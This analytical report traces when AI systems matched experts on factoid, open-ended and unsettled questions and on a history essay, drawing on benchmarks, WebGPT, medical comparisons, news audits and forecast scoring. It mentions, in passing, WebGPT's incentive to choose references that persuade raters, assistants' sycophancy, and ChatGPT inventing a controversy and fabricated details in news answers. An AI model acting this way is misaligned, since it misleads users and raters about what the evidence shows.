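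*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's FACTS tests, which cover both ways of answering. FACTS Parametric has 2,104 closed-book questions based on what users wanted to know, such as who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*. Its makers kept only questions that five freely downloadable models all got wrong. FACTS Search has 1,884 questions, and every model uses the same search engine. The table adds scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which led both tests when *AI Benchmark Digest* reported them in March 2026 (Doroshenko, 2026).

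| Model | FACTS Parametric (no search) | FACTS Search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (March 2026) | 78.9% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% |

The two columns use different questions, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of search. But the closed-book scores range from 16% to 79%, while the search scores are much closer together. GPT-5 mini answers few closed-book questions correctly but gets two-thirds of the search questions right.

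The best model fails about one in seven questions on FACTS Search, even though searching makes scores on SimpleQA nearly perfect, because FACTS Search is hard on purpose. One question requires the model to identify three Olympic boxers from clues and add up their years of birth. For another part of the test, people wrote questions whose answers don't appear on the first page of search results. Such questions are close to the opposite of "easily Googleable", so failing them doesn't count against a system in the survey's comparison.

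Google's models lead tests that Google wrote, so Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* recommends caution about the rankings, though it credits Google with publishing its methods. The data-science site Kaggle holds the private questions and runs the models (Google DeepMind, 2025), but Google owns Kaggle. For the closed-book test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the reference answers, which people then checked, and it also grades the replies. This matters little for judging whether search works, because models from every company did well with search.

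### Who stands in for the expert?

None of these tests compares a model with a relevant expert using a browser on the same simple questions. The best substitute is OpenAI's quality check of SimpleQA, in which Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions, citing web sources. ChatGPT graded the answers, and the researchers then examined every one it had marked wrong.

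| Result | Answers |
|---|---|
| Marked correct | 944 |
| Correct, but ChatGPT marked it wrong | 15 |
| Incomplete, such as a year where the question required a month too | 7 |
| Contradicted the source that the trainer cited | 6 |
| The question or reference answer was at fault | 28 |

OpenAI's estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are unreliable is based on the last row. In one case, two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. Excluding the 28 questions in that row, the trainer answered 959 of 972 correctly, or 98.7%.

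The trainer was not an expert on Canadian television or Colombian towns, but on questions this simple, expertise probably adds little beyond a better sense of which websites to trust. The question set also favoured people, because it included only questions for which two trainers had already searched for the answer and agreed. An expert would therefore probably score about 98% or 99%.

ChatGPT graded the trainer's answers as 94.4% correct, with a sampling error of about 1.4 percentage points either way. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored higher, at 97.1%. If OpenAI's estimate of how many reference answers are faulty is correct, a system that answered every question correctly would get about the same score as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

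That lead is too uncertain to count as a win. DeepSeek reported its own score and may have marked answers differently from OpenAI. OpenAI also published the questions and answers in 2024, so a model could have learned them in training or found them while searching. It is safer to conclude that the result was a draw or a very small lead for the model.

Models have clearly beaten specialists on a different kind of test, GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions meant to be impossible to answer by Googling. According to CodeSOTA's *reasoning benchmarks*, specialists with PhDs get about 65% in their own fields, while Gemini 3 Pro gets 91.9%. This makes it less likely that an expert's background knowledge would be enough for them to win the survey's contest. But GPQA Diamond doesn't test looking up easy facts, which experts rarely get wrong.

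On the lenient reading, a system has to match or slightly exceed a careful human searcher's average accuracy over a large set of simple questions. The earliest date this evidence supports is **September 2025**, when Haas and colleagues published their near-perfect result. The true date is probably earlier. Search-assisted chatbots had been on sale since 2023, and by 2024 a well-resourced lab could very likely have built a system that passed, but these tests didn't include products from those years. If speed counts as part of "better", 2023 is a reasonable answer.

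### Oleander and lizards

The survey's two sample questions behave very differently in a contest like this.

The poison in oleander is oleandrin, one of a family of compounds called cardiac glycosides, which can stop the heart. The name appears on many web pages, so a model could easily learn it in training, and a search returns it immediately. A toxicologist would give the same answer as the model, and either might add that the plant contains several related compounds. It's hard to see how any system could answer this question better than the expert.

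The lizard question turns on whether introduced species count. Besides the three native species, the common wall lizard and the western green lizard breed in Great Britain, but people introduced them. (The green lizard is native to Jersey, which is not part of Great Britain.)

| Answer | If only native species count | If established introduced species count too |
|---|---|---|
| "Three" | Right | Wrong |
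| "Five" | Wrong | Right |
| "Three native species, and two that people introduced" | Right | Right |

A herpetologist would surely give the third answer. A system that replied "three" would draw if the judge had only native species in mind, and lose if the judge wanted a complete answer. To win, its answer would have to be clearer or more complete than the herpetologist's. It might win if the herpetologist answered in a hurry and forgot the introduced species.

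The question would not have qualified for SimpleQA, whose trainers had to write questions with a single indisputable answer. Under the marking rules that Haas and colleagues adopted, a reply that offers several candidates must commit to one of them, or it counts as not attempted. A marker could therefore give full credit to "three" and none to a reply that said three or five, depending on the definition. Short-answer tests leave out the questions on which a system could be better than an expert, because their makers need answers that a program can mark.

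### Average accuracy and "any" question

High average accuracy doesn't guarantee success on any particular question. If errors are independent, a system that is right 97% of the time has only a 5% chance of answering 100 questions in a row correctly. At 99% accuracy the chance is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%. The trainer's 98.7% accuracy gives a 27% chance, so people would probably miss at least one question too.

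The survey's condition is harder still to meet because the system has to outperform an expert. Suppose a system gets 99% of simple questions right, an expert gets 98.7%, and their errors are unrelated. Over 1,000 questions, the results would be roughly as follows.

| | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 977 |
| Only the system right | 13 |
| Only the expert right | 10 |

The system is better on average, but out of 1,000 questions it does strictly better than the expert on only 13 and worse on ten. If "any" means every question, no system could meet the condition against an expert who is usually right.

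A fairer strict reading would allow draws and require only that the system never does worse than the expert. Current models don't meet that standard either. Gemini 3 Pro did not correctly answer 12% of the questions it attempted on FACTS Search, though these are much harder than the survey's. DeepSeek's score of 97.1% suggests that the error rate on simple questions is far lower but not zero, even after allowing for faulty reference answers.

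The same model can also be right about a fact in one setting and wrong in another. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) compared 16 models' answers to factual questions asked alone with their answers to the same questions asked as part of a more complex request. A model might give Einstein's year of birth correctly when that was the whole question, but get it wrong when writing about his life. Accuracy also fell at some positions in the longer request, and right and wrong answers both tended to come in runs. An expert who had just looked up a date would be much less likely to get it wrong later in the same answer.

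Only a large trial could show that a system had met even the fairer strict reading. The system would have to answer about 3,000 questions without once losing to an expert on that question's subject for testers to be 95% confident that it loses on fewer than one question in 1,000. The questions would also have to be new, since models may have seen the published ones.

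## When did AI give better answers to open-ended and unsettled questions?

In December 2021 OpenAI published a system that searched the web and wrote explanations. Raters slightly preferred its explanations to those of educated people using the same browser. By spring 2023, health professionals preferred ChatGPT's answers to ones that doctors had posted online. It is much less clear whether any system gives better answers than an expert who looks things up. For unsettled questions, the survey required only "good answers", without defining "good". Journalists who checked AI assistants in 2025 found significant problems in nearly half of their answers about the news.

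### How WebGPT looked things up

The OpenAI system, described in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), was a version of GPT-3 trained to use a text-only web browser. At each step, the model read part of a web page and a summary of its progress, which was its only memory of earlier steps. It then typed one command to run a search, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll or quote a passage.

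To answer the survey's question about dimming lights, WebGPT might have searched for "lights dim when microwave starts", opened an electrician's page, quoted two sentences about voltage and ended the search. It would then have written its answer from the question and the saved quotes, citing the quotes as references.

The training and the final system worked as follows.

1. **Imitation.** Contractors used the same browser to answer about 6,200 questions, and the model learned to copy their commands and answers.
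2. **Preferences.** Contractors compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. From these choices a second model learned to give each answer a score, r. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is then 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))), so a lead of one point means a 73% chance.
3. **Selection.** The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one with the highest score.

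Most of the questions came from Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. These questions are similar to the survey's open-ended ones.

Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the contractors' answers 56% of the time and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time, with ties counted as half.

Selection made a big difference, as raters preferred the best of 64 answers to a single attempt by the imitation-trained model 68% of the time. In the formula above, 68% is a lead of 0.75 points, and the 56% result against the contractors is a lead of 0.24. A single attempt would have trailed the contractors by about half a point, and raters would have preferred it 37% of the time. This is a rough estimate because people's preferences don't always add up this way. But a program, not a person, chose among the 64 attempts, so it is fair to treat the selection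 as part of the system.

The 69% result is more impressive than the 56% result but less informative. Nakano and colleagues point out that many ELI5 questions get only a few low-effort answers, and that people go there for original explanations rather than ones they could find on the web. They removed WebGPT's references before this comparison, but its answers still differed in style from Reddit posts.

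### Were the contractors experts?

The 56 contractors generally had a degree and spent about 15 minutes on each answer. Five of them did about half of the work. Nakano and colleagues did not match the contractors to questions in their own fields. They had internet access, as the survey requires, but were not "relevant experts".

In one of their published answers, on why society considers some words bad, a contractor mistakenly wrote that a racist comparison dates back "hundreds of centuries", which would put it in the Stone Age. The error came from the web page that the contractor had quoted, and a historian would probably have noticed it.

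The raters were contractors too, and OpenAI did not require them to research the answers independently. They checked whether each claim had a reliable reference or was common knowledge, so a false claim with a respectable-looking source could pass. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that this gives a model an incentive to choose references that will convince raters, even if those references don't fairly represent the evidence. Two raters agreed about which answer was better 73% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one of them was neutral.

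WebGPT therefore narrowly beat educated generalists, as judged by other educated generalists. The result still matters because a generalist with a browser can do quite well on easily searched questions.

### Why are long answers so hard to judge?

In March 2022 the AI company DeepMind described a similar system, GopherCite, in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues). GopherCite sent each question to Google, wrote several answers with a word-for-word quotation, and submitted the one that a scoring model rated highest. Raters found 67% of its answers to 121 ELI5 questions both plausible and supported by the quotation. The figure rose to 80% when GopherCite could decline the 30% of questions on which its confidence was lowest.

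Raters preferred GopherCite's answers to the top Reddit answers 42.9% of the time, with a 90% confidence interval from about 35% to 50%. Comparing this with WebGPT's 69% doesn't show which system was better, because the raters and questions differed. Menick and colleagues also used only Reddit answers that contained links, which were better than average.

Raters often chose between answers based on their structure. One rater said it was hard to decide when both answers seemed to give the same information in different words. An answer could be "supported" without being true, because its quotation could come from a mistaken web page or a work of fiction.

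Automatic marking is even less reliable. Before WebGPT, researchers often used a measure called ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even with other words in between. If the series has L words and the texts have m and n words, a common version of the score is

2L / (m + n)

Suppose the reference answer is "lights dim because the oven draws a large current". The nonsensical answer "lights dim because the ghost draws a large breath" shares seven of its nine words and scores 78%, while the sensible answer "starting the microwave briefly lowers the voltage" shares only "the" and scores 12.5%.

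The same problem occurs with real answers. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, found that copying the question five times scored 20.0 on ELI5, higher than the 16.1 of RAG, a system that looked up documents. Their own system scored 24.4, above the 21.2 for the longest human answers. But when people compared the system's answers with human ones, they preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time, and the rest were ties.

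Even those human judgements had weaknesses. Most of the judges were computer science graduate students, who told Krishna and colleagues that they were often unfamiliar with the topics and struggled to tell whether an answer was correct. They spent about two minutes on each pair of answers.

Krishna and colleagues also replaced the documents their system had retrieved with random paragraphs from Wikipedia. Judges preferred the answers based on the retrieved documents only slightly more often, 40% of the time compared with 33% for those based on random paragraphs. One reason may be that at least 81% of the test questions also appeared in the training set in paraphrased form. A system can therefore run a search without using anything it finds, in which case it wouldn't meet the survey's condition that it find its answers on the internet. WebGPT more convincingly met this condition because it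 wrote its answers from passages it had quoted.

### What did specialists prefer?

Specialists are better able than students or contractors to spot a wrong explanation. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues hired experts in seven fields. The experts, who each had at least a bachelor's degree in their field, compared popular Reddit answers with answers from text-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3 that did not search the web.

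| Field | Experts | How often they preferred GPT-3's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 2 | 90% |
| Law | 1 | 90% |
| Physics | 2 | 65% |
| Technology | 1 | 60% |
| Biology | 3 | 53.3% |
| Chemistry | 1 | 50% |
| History | 3 | 24.4% |

The published average of 61.8% gives each field equal weight, even though history had 15 questions and three experts, while law had ten questions and one expert. If each of the 145 judgements is weighted equally instead, the experts preferred GPT-3 only 54% of the time.

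GPT-3's poor result in history is the most reliable in the table, because it rests on the most judgements and the three historians agreed with each other more than experts in any other field did. Xu and colleagues suggest that history had the longest and most complex questions and human answers. Some of the questions came from AskHistorians, a Reddit forum with unusually strict rules about answers, so the human answers may also have been better than in other fields.

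When explaining their choices, the experts mentioned factual accuracy almost twice as often as WebGPT's raters did. One expert rejected an answer for wrongly claiming that blood thinners break up clots. The experts were also more likely to choose an answer because it was complete, while WebGPT's raters more often favored short, specific ones. WebGPT's 56% might well have been lower with specialist judges.

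### ChatGPT against doctors

Medicine has the most direct comparisons between chatbots and working experts. *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) used 195 patient questions from Reddit that verified physicians had answered. According to Physician's Weekly (2023), the researchers entered each question into a new ChatGPT session, then showed health professionals both answers in random order without saying who wrote them. The review *Leveraging Generative AI and Large Language Models* reports that the professionals preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They also rated its answers higher for quality and empathy.

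The doctors were posting on Reddit, so they could have looked things up online, but nobody knows whether they did. They were helping strangers in their spare time and wrote much shorter replies than ChatGPT did. A doctor given 20 minutes and told to write the best possible answer would have been harder to beat.

Preference is also a poor measure of accuracy, because a long, kind answer with one dangerous error can look better than a short, correct one. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the comparison with members of the public, who also rated the chatbot's answers higher. But their ratings depended partly on who they thought had written the answers. They perceived the most empathy in chatbot answers that they were told a doctor had written. Ayers and colleagues avoided this effect by hiding who wrote each answer, though ChatGPT's style may have revealed which ones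 were its own.

ChatGPT did worse against experts on harder questions. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, health professionals, mostly doctors, submitted complicated questions about drug treatment. Evaluators rated the information in ChatGPT's answers markedly lower in quality than the information in the physicians', and they found factual errors in ChatGPT's answers three to eight times as often. These questions were not "easily Googleable", so the result is only partial evidence against ChatGPT on the survey's task. It does show that a preference for ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions doesn't extend to every question in the same field.

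A test using questions from a hospital planning meeting came closer to the survey's standard of an expert who can look things up. *Artificial intelligence chatbot vs pathology faculty and residents* compared the ChatGPT version of 30 January 2023 with senior pathologists and with trainees, some of whom researched the questions first. Two specialists scored the answers without knowing who wrote them.

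| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Senior pathologists | 4.75 |
| ChatGPT | 4.10 |
| Trainees who did research | 3.50 |
| Trainees who did not | 2.87 |

The senior pathologists scored higher on average than ChatGPT, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study concludes that ChatGPT's answers were comparable to theirs, which is too generous, because a small test can easily miss a real difference. ChatGPT scored higher than the trainees who had done research, but that difference wasn't significant either.

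### Newer models, the same weak opponents

*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* later repeated the Reddit comparison with models from 2025, asking assessors whether answers met ten standards. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received more than 90% favourable ratings on nine of the ten. GPT-5 reached that level on seven, falling short on empathy, references and recognising uncertainty. Replies from accounts marked as physicians received at least 45% unfavourable ratings on nine standards, and both models did better than the physicians on every standard except references.

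This win is much clearer than the one in 2023, and it covers more than general preference. But the human answers were still quick replies posted on Reddit. Beating them by a wider margin each year may not show how a system would compare with a well-prepared specialist.

Judging may also become harder as the answers improve. In March 2026 *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* reported agreement of only 55% between five experts who ranked long research reports by AI systems that search the web. The test didn't directly compare AI reports with human ones. But if experts can't agree about which of two AI reports is better, it would also be hard to establish that an AI system had narrowly beaten a human expert.

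### Two dates for open-ended questions

If a careful person with a browser can substitute for the expert, the earliest date is **December 2021**, when WebGPT narrowly beat its contractors. WebGPT also found its answers on the internet, as the survey requires. The WebGPT paper appeared six months before the 2022 survey opened.

On the same reading, the date for factoid questions was September 2025. That is later than the WebGPT date, but explanations probably weren't easier for AI than simple facts. A correct short answer can usually only tie with another correct answer, which makes it hard to do better. The factoid date is also based on measured accuracy, while the WebGPT date is based on raters' preferences.

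If the comparison must be with real experts, the date could be April 2023, when Ayers and colleagues published their study comparing ChatGPT with physicians. ChatGPT answered without using search, but a leading lab could very likely have built a search-assisted chatbot that did as well.

Under the strict reading, a system must beat relevant experts who have had time to research. The questions must come from many fields, and other specialists must judge accuracy without knowing who wrote each answer. **None of these studies establishes when a system first met that standard.** The ChatGPT of early 2023 would probably have failed, given its scores against senior pathologists. The best models of 2026 might well pass, since information on the questions is easy to search for. If "any" question is taken literally, the standard is impossible to meet, as it is for factoid questions.

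### What should a good answer to an unsettled question contain?

A reasonable standard is that an answer should give the main evidence on each side, explain how strong it is, and be no more certain than the evidence allows. The survey's three examples require this in different ways.

| Question | What the evidence supports | What is still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Is the thylacine extinct? | Almost certainly. The last known animal died in 1936, and nobody has confirmed a sighting since | When the last wild one died, and whether a few survived for decades |
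| How safe is a visit to a chiropractor? | Soreness afterwards is common and serious harm is rare | How often neck manipulation causes a stroke. Some patients may go because an artery in the neck has already torn and is causing them pain |
| What causes the demographic transition? | Death rates usually fall first, as disease and hunger decline, and birth rates follow | How much of the fall in births is due to child survival, schooling, the cost of raising children or contraception |

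A balanced answer need not give each side equal space. "Experts disagree about whether the thylacine survives" would be a bad answer because it presents a remote possibility as about as likely as not. For the demographic transition, an answer that listed several causes and explained why researchers weigh them differently would be better than one that named a single cause. It could usefully mention France, where the birth rate began to fall before the country had industrialised much.

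An answer about chiropractors should also depend on the person. Someone with back pain who wants a massage-like treatment faces different risks from someone who plans to have their neck manipulated.

Calibration is the usual measure of whether a system expresses the right amount of certainty. A well-calibrated system is right about 90% of the time when it says it is 90% sure. If 140 of 200 such claims were true, its accuracy would be 70%, and it would be overconfident by 20 percentage points. This method works for questions with known answers. Because the thylacine question has no known answer, testers would have to compare the system's confidence with that of zoologists, or hope that good calibration on settled questions carries over to unsettled ones.

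A model can learn from its training which capital cities it tends to get wrong. That ability may not carry over very well to questions that nobody can mark right or wrong, because the model receives no correction on them.

### Does the wording of the question change the answer?

An answer to an unsettled question should also not depend on what the user seems to believe. Nakano and colleagues tested for this using 20 conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. They wrote a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each, such as "Do carrots help people see in the dark?" and "How many carrots should a person eat to see in the dark?"

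WebGPT tended to give inaccurate answers more often when a question affirmed a false belief, though Nakano and colleagues call this result only suggestive because they tested 60 questions. The model usually rejected the false belief, and they found no clear evidence that a question's wording affected whether it did.

These topics mostly have settled answers, which makes them easier to mark than the survey's examples. The same weakness could do more harm where the evidence is mixed. For example, a search-assisted model could find plenty of web pages to support an answer to either "Why are chiropractors dangerous?" or "Why are chiropractors safe?", and write a well-referenced answer without mentioning the other side.

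WebGPT gave a sensible answer to at least one unsettled question, which was why some words are considered bad. It wrote that there was no single answer because words have different histories and meanings in different cultures. This example was chosen at random, though three of its five references came from the same radio station's page. One example can't show how often WebGPT answered such questions well.

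### How did AI assistants do on the news?

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU, 2025) was the largest test of balance and sourcing, and it covered current events. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked on it with the BBC and other members in 18 countries and 14 languages. Professional journalists reviewed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity. They checked accuracy, sources, the separation of opinion from fact, the assistant's own editorial slant, and whether a non-expert would get enough context (Markowska, 2026, *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*).

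The table's broadest figure comes from Pew Research Center's *New research shows AI assistants often misrepresent news content*. The other rates come from *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, published by AIB, a broadcasters' trade association.

| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any problem, including minor ones | 81% |
| At least one significant problem | 45% |
| Serious problems with sources, such as missing or misleading attributions | 31% |
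| Major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information | 20% |

Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35%. The overall rate of 45% therefore somewhat overstates how often a typical assistant had problems, though 35% is still high.

The study has limits as evidence about the survey's task. News changes quickly, so an answer that was correct last month can be wrong today, which is rarely a problem for questions about the demographic transition. The journalists also knew they were reviewing AI answers, and their employers had an interest in the result because assistants compete with broadcasters for audiences. The headline rates also weren't compared with rates for human writers. Journalists who applied the same standards to a colleague's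 quick summary would find faults there too, though presumably few invented sources.

Its categories are still close to what a good answer to an unsettled question needs. The EBU and BBC also published a guide to the errors, which includes an over-confident tone and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Either would spoil an answer about chiropractors even if all its facts were correct.

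The EBU and BBC report improvements in AI assistants since an earlier BBC study, but they caution that their new results, which come from many broadcasters, can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

### Follow-ups in 2026

In January 2026 Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a Polish readership research organisation, presented a repeat of the study in Poland. Markowska, who works there, reports similar results. The European Broadcasting Union was still quoting the October 2025 rates in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

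A smaller test found worse problems with sources. Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for the day's main news in Quebec every day for a month and required a specific web address for each item. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that 311 of the 839 addresses led to an article, and that the chatbot had summarised the article accurately for 142 of those, or 17% of all the addresses. Exact web addresses are a demanding test, because one wrong character breaks a link even if the story is real.

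Roy also found ChatGPT inventing a controversy. It claimed that an incident had "reignited the debate on road safety in rural areas", but the article mentioned no such debate and Roy knew of none. A check of names and dates would miss this error, and it is particularly damaging for unsettled questions, where the reader wants to know what people actually disagree about.

*Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes a similar pattern, in which chatbots can get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, which can make conspiracy theories seem more legitimate. In September 2026 the press-freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders found that chatbots were passing on material from sanctioned Russian state outlets (Euronews, *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds*, 2026). When a question is disputed,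 unlike the question of which poison oleander contains, a model that searches the web also has to select trustworthy pages.

### Two dates for unsettled questions

On the lenient reading, a system has to give answers that informed people usually consider good. The best early evidence is again the comparison by Ayers and colleagues, published in **April 2023**. Health professionals rated ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions highly, and many of those questions have no definite answer because nobody online has examined the patient. ChatGPT could probably have done this when it was released a few months earlier. The evidence covers only medicine, and the professionals were not specifically rating how well ChatGPT handled uncertainty.

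On the strict reading, good answers have to be the norm across subjects, with fair weighting, suitable confidence and sources that support the claims. The assistants that the broadcasters tested in 2025 did not meet this standard for news, so the date is **after October 2025** if news is a fair test. News may be too hard a test, because a model that does badly on this morning's headlines could still do well on subjects with decades of careful writing about them, such as the thylacine and the demographic transition.

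The companies have also updated their assistants since then. To find out whether the current ones meet the strict standard, zoologists, doctors and demographers would have to grade their answers to many questions like the survey's, mixed with answers by people, without knowing which were which. They would also need to ask each question in several ways to see whether the answer changed with the user's apparent opinion.

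## How early or late did the milestones arrive?

Most of the forecasts were too late. If AI could first write the history essay when GPT-4 was released in March 2023, the 2016 panel's aggregate forecast was 2.8 years too late and the 2022 panel's median was 2.3 years too late. The main exception is factoid questions, because the 2016 panel expected AI to beat an expert at them several years before there is good evidence that it did. Stricter readings of the tasks would make many of the late forecasts less late, and could make them too early.

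### Two scorings from 2023

Levermore (2023) scored all 32 tasks in March 2023 and judged that AI had done ten by February, including the three question-answering tasks but not the essay. In June, Alexander dated the three question-answering tasks to 2022 and the essay to 2023. The errors in the last two columns are the forecast years Alexander listed minus his arrival years.

| Task | Levermore: met by February 2023? | Alexander: year met | Error of the 2016 forecast | Error of the 2022 forecast |
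|---|---|---|---|---|
| History essay | No | 2023 | None | 2 years too late |
| Factoid question | Yes | 2022 | 1 year too early | 4.5 years too late |
| Open-ended question | Yes | 2022 | 4 years too late | 5 years too late |
| Unsettled question | Yes | 2022 | 4 years too late | 10 years too late |

Levermore used only the raw medians from the fixed-probabilities framing, because none of the dates in the fixed-years framing had arrived. By his count, February 2023 was six and a half years after the survey. He allowed a lab one year to build and disclose a system, so he treated anything public by February 2023 as feasible five and a half years after the survey. He then looked up the probability the panel had given for that point.

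When 5.5 years fell between two of the panel's answers, he took the lower probability rather than drawing a curve between them. For the essay, the panel's medians were a 10% chance after two years and 50% after seven, so he recorded 10%. He acknowledges that this rounding is unfair to the panel.

To grade the result he used the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − o)²

over all the forecasts. Here p is the probability the panel gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and somebody who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. The panel scored 0.21. Levermore also tried making every forecast 1.5 times longer or shorter, and both changes made the score worse. He concluded that the experts had done "a fairly good job".

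That doesn't hold for the four tasks here. The panel scores 0.81 each on open-ended questions and unsettled ones, because Levermore recorded a 10% chance for each and judged that both had happened. It scores 0.25 on factoid questions and 0.01 on the essay. The average is 0.47, far worse than answering 50% every time. Rounding doesn't explain this, because smooth curves through the medians also give 0.47. The overall score is good in large part because of 18 tasks, including the essay, that he recorded at 10% and judged not to have happened.

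Alexander graded the list "as best I can" and also used three judges, who ruled that ChatGPT had reached five new milestones. Three of those appear, from his table, to be the question-answering tasks. He rounded nearly all dates to whole years, which can hide an error of several months.

Alexander and Levermore were both generous about factoid questions, because the first version of ChatGPT couldn't search the web, which the survey required, and often invented facts. Their dates for open-ended questions are arguably too late, because OpenAI had published WebGPT in December 2021. The two scorings also aren't independent, because Alexander discussed Levermore's verdicts with him in the comments under Levermore's post while working on his own.

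### The argument about the essay

The essay verdict surprised Alexander, who thought writing school essays was a central use of ChatGPT. Other readers objected too. Levermore replied that he had looked for an essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had earned high marks and couldn't find one. He thought somebody would have announced it by then if it had happened.

He cited the evidence he had found:

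- A high-school teacher judged two history essays by ChatGPT to be below average, worth 9 out of 20 or less.
- A university essay on social policy, assembled from hand-picked ChatGPT paragraphs, got a passing mark of 53.
- A newspaper reported that academics had generated exam answers they said would earn an undergraduate full marks. It gave no source, and Levermore thought there would be more evidence if the claim were true.

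A reader countered with a press report about Antony Aumann, a philosophy professor at Northern Michigan University. Aumann had read what he called the best paper in his class, on the morality of burqa bans, and the student then admitted using ChatGPT. Levermore wasn't persuaded because the student might have written part of it, which is a fair objection to counting the paper as ChatGPT's unaided work.

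In the most relevant test, later in the same discussion, a history teacher marked an essay ChatGPT had written on the survey's question about whaling. The prompt told ChatGPT to write as the best student in the class. The teacher gave the essay 5 out of 9, or perhaps a 6, on the scale for 14- to 16-year-olds in the UK, where a 7 is roughly the old A. She praised its structure but wanted deeper analysis and more historical detail. The prompt asked for 1,200 words and ChatGPT wrote fewer than 500, so a fuller answer might have scored higher.

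One essay marked by a friend of the person running the test is little evidence. But the test had the right question, the right school level and a teacher of the right subject, which few of the larger trials had. The mark is also consistent with the other history marks for the first version of ChatGPT, such as the 9 out of 15 in Bavaria. Levermore's argument from silence was weak, because teachers rarely publish the marks they give, but his verdict on that version was probably correct.

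Levermore's verdict on the milestone is harder to defend because of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. A reader pointed to essays by Bing, and Levermore agreed that they met the standard. He kept his verdict because he considered Bing too recent for his February cut-off, though he conceded that OpenAI had obviously built the underlying model before then. Under the survey's definition, a model is feasible once a lab has built it, even if the public can't use it. Bing missed the cut-off only because Levermore also required the lab to have disclosed the model.

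He later wrote that he thought GPT-4 met the criteria, and in his running tally he lists the essay milestone as false for January 2023 and true for January 2024. He and Alexander therefore hardly disagree about when the essay arrived, since "not by February 2023" and "in 2023" are compatible answers.

Changing that one verdict would have raised the essay's score from 0.01 to 0.81 and the average over 32 tasks by 0.025. The panel's overall score would have gone from 0.21 to 0.24, almost the same as if it had answered 50% to everything.

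### What "feasible" does to the dates

A task is "feasible" if a leading lab could do it within a year, so any task a lab has publicly demonstrated was feasible about a year earlier.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so whatever ChatGPT could do was feasible by about the end of November 2021, more than six months before the 2022 survey opened on 12 June 2022. Whatever GPT-4 could do was feasible by the middle of March 2022, also before the survey opened. If either model counts as the first to do a task, the correct answer to the 2022 question for that task was zero years.

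A year is the minimum adjustment, and nobody can say how much larger the true one is.

This relies little on hindsight, because OpenAI already had GPT-3 and WebGPT by the end of 2021, and ChatGPT was a further development of the same approach. Hindsight would matter more if a lab needed a discovery that another group made halfway through the year, because an observer at the start would not have said that the lab could do it. The survey's wording doesn't settle whether "could" allows for such help.

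The adjustment adds a year to the error of any forecast that was too late and subtracts a year from the error of any that was too early. The 2016 aggregate forecast for the essay goes from 2.8 years too late to 3.8. The 2022 panel's essay forecast, which was three years, goes from 2.3 years too late to only 3. Panelists couldn't answer with fewer than zero years, so their forecast can't be too late by more than its own length.

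The tables below use demonstration dates without this adjustment, since those are the dates that other people can check.

### How far off was each forecast?

The next table gives times in years from the middle of each survey period, 31 May 2016 and 8 July 2022. A plus sign means that AI did the task sooner than forecast. The arrival dates come from a lenient reading of the evidence, except that the essay is dated to GPT-4's release instead of four months later, when a Harvard teaching assistant gave its work an A.

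| Task | Arrival, lenient reading | 2016 raw median, fixed-probabilities | 2016 aggregate forecast | 2016 raw median, fixed-years | 2022 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History essay | March 2023 | +0.2 | +2.8 | +13.2 | +2.3 |
| Factoid question | September 2025 | −4.3 | −2.1 | +0.7 | +1.3 |
| Open-ended question | December 2021 | +4.5 | +4.3 | +4.5 | +5.0 |
| Unsettled question | April 2023 | +3.1 | +3.1 | +6.4 | +9.2 |

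GPT-4 came out 6.8 years after the middle of the 2016 survey. The aggregate forecast for the essay was 9.6 years, so the milestone arrived 2.8 years early. The 2022 panel forecast five years for open-ended questions, but WebGPT had come out half a year before the panel answered, so the error is the full five years.

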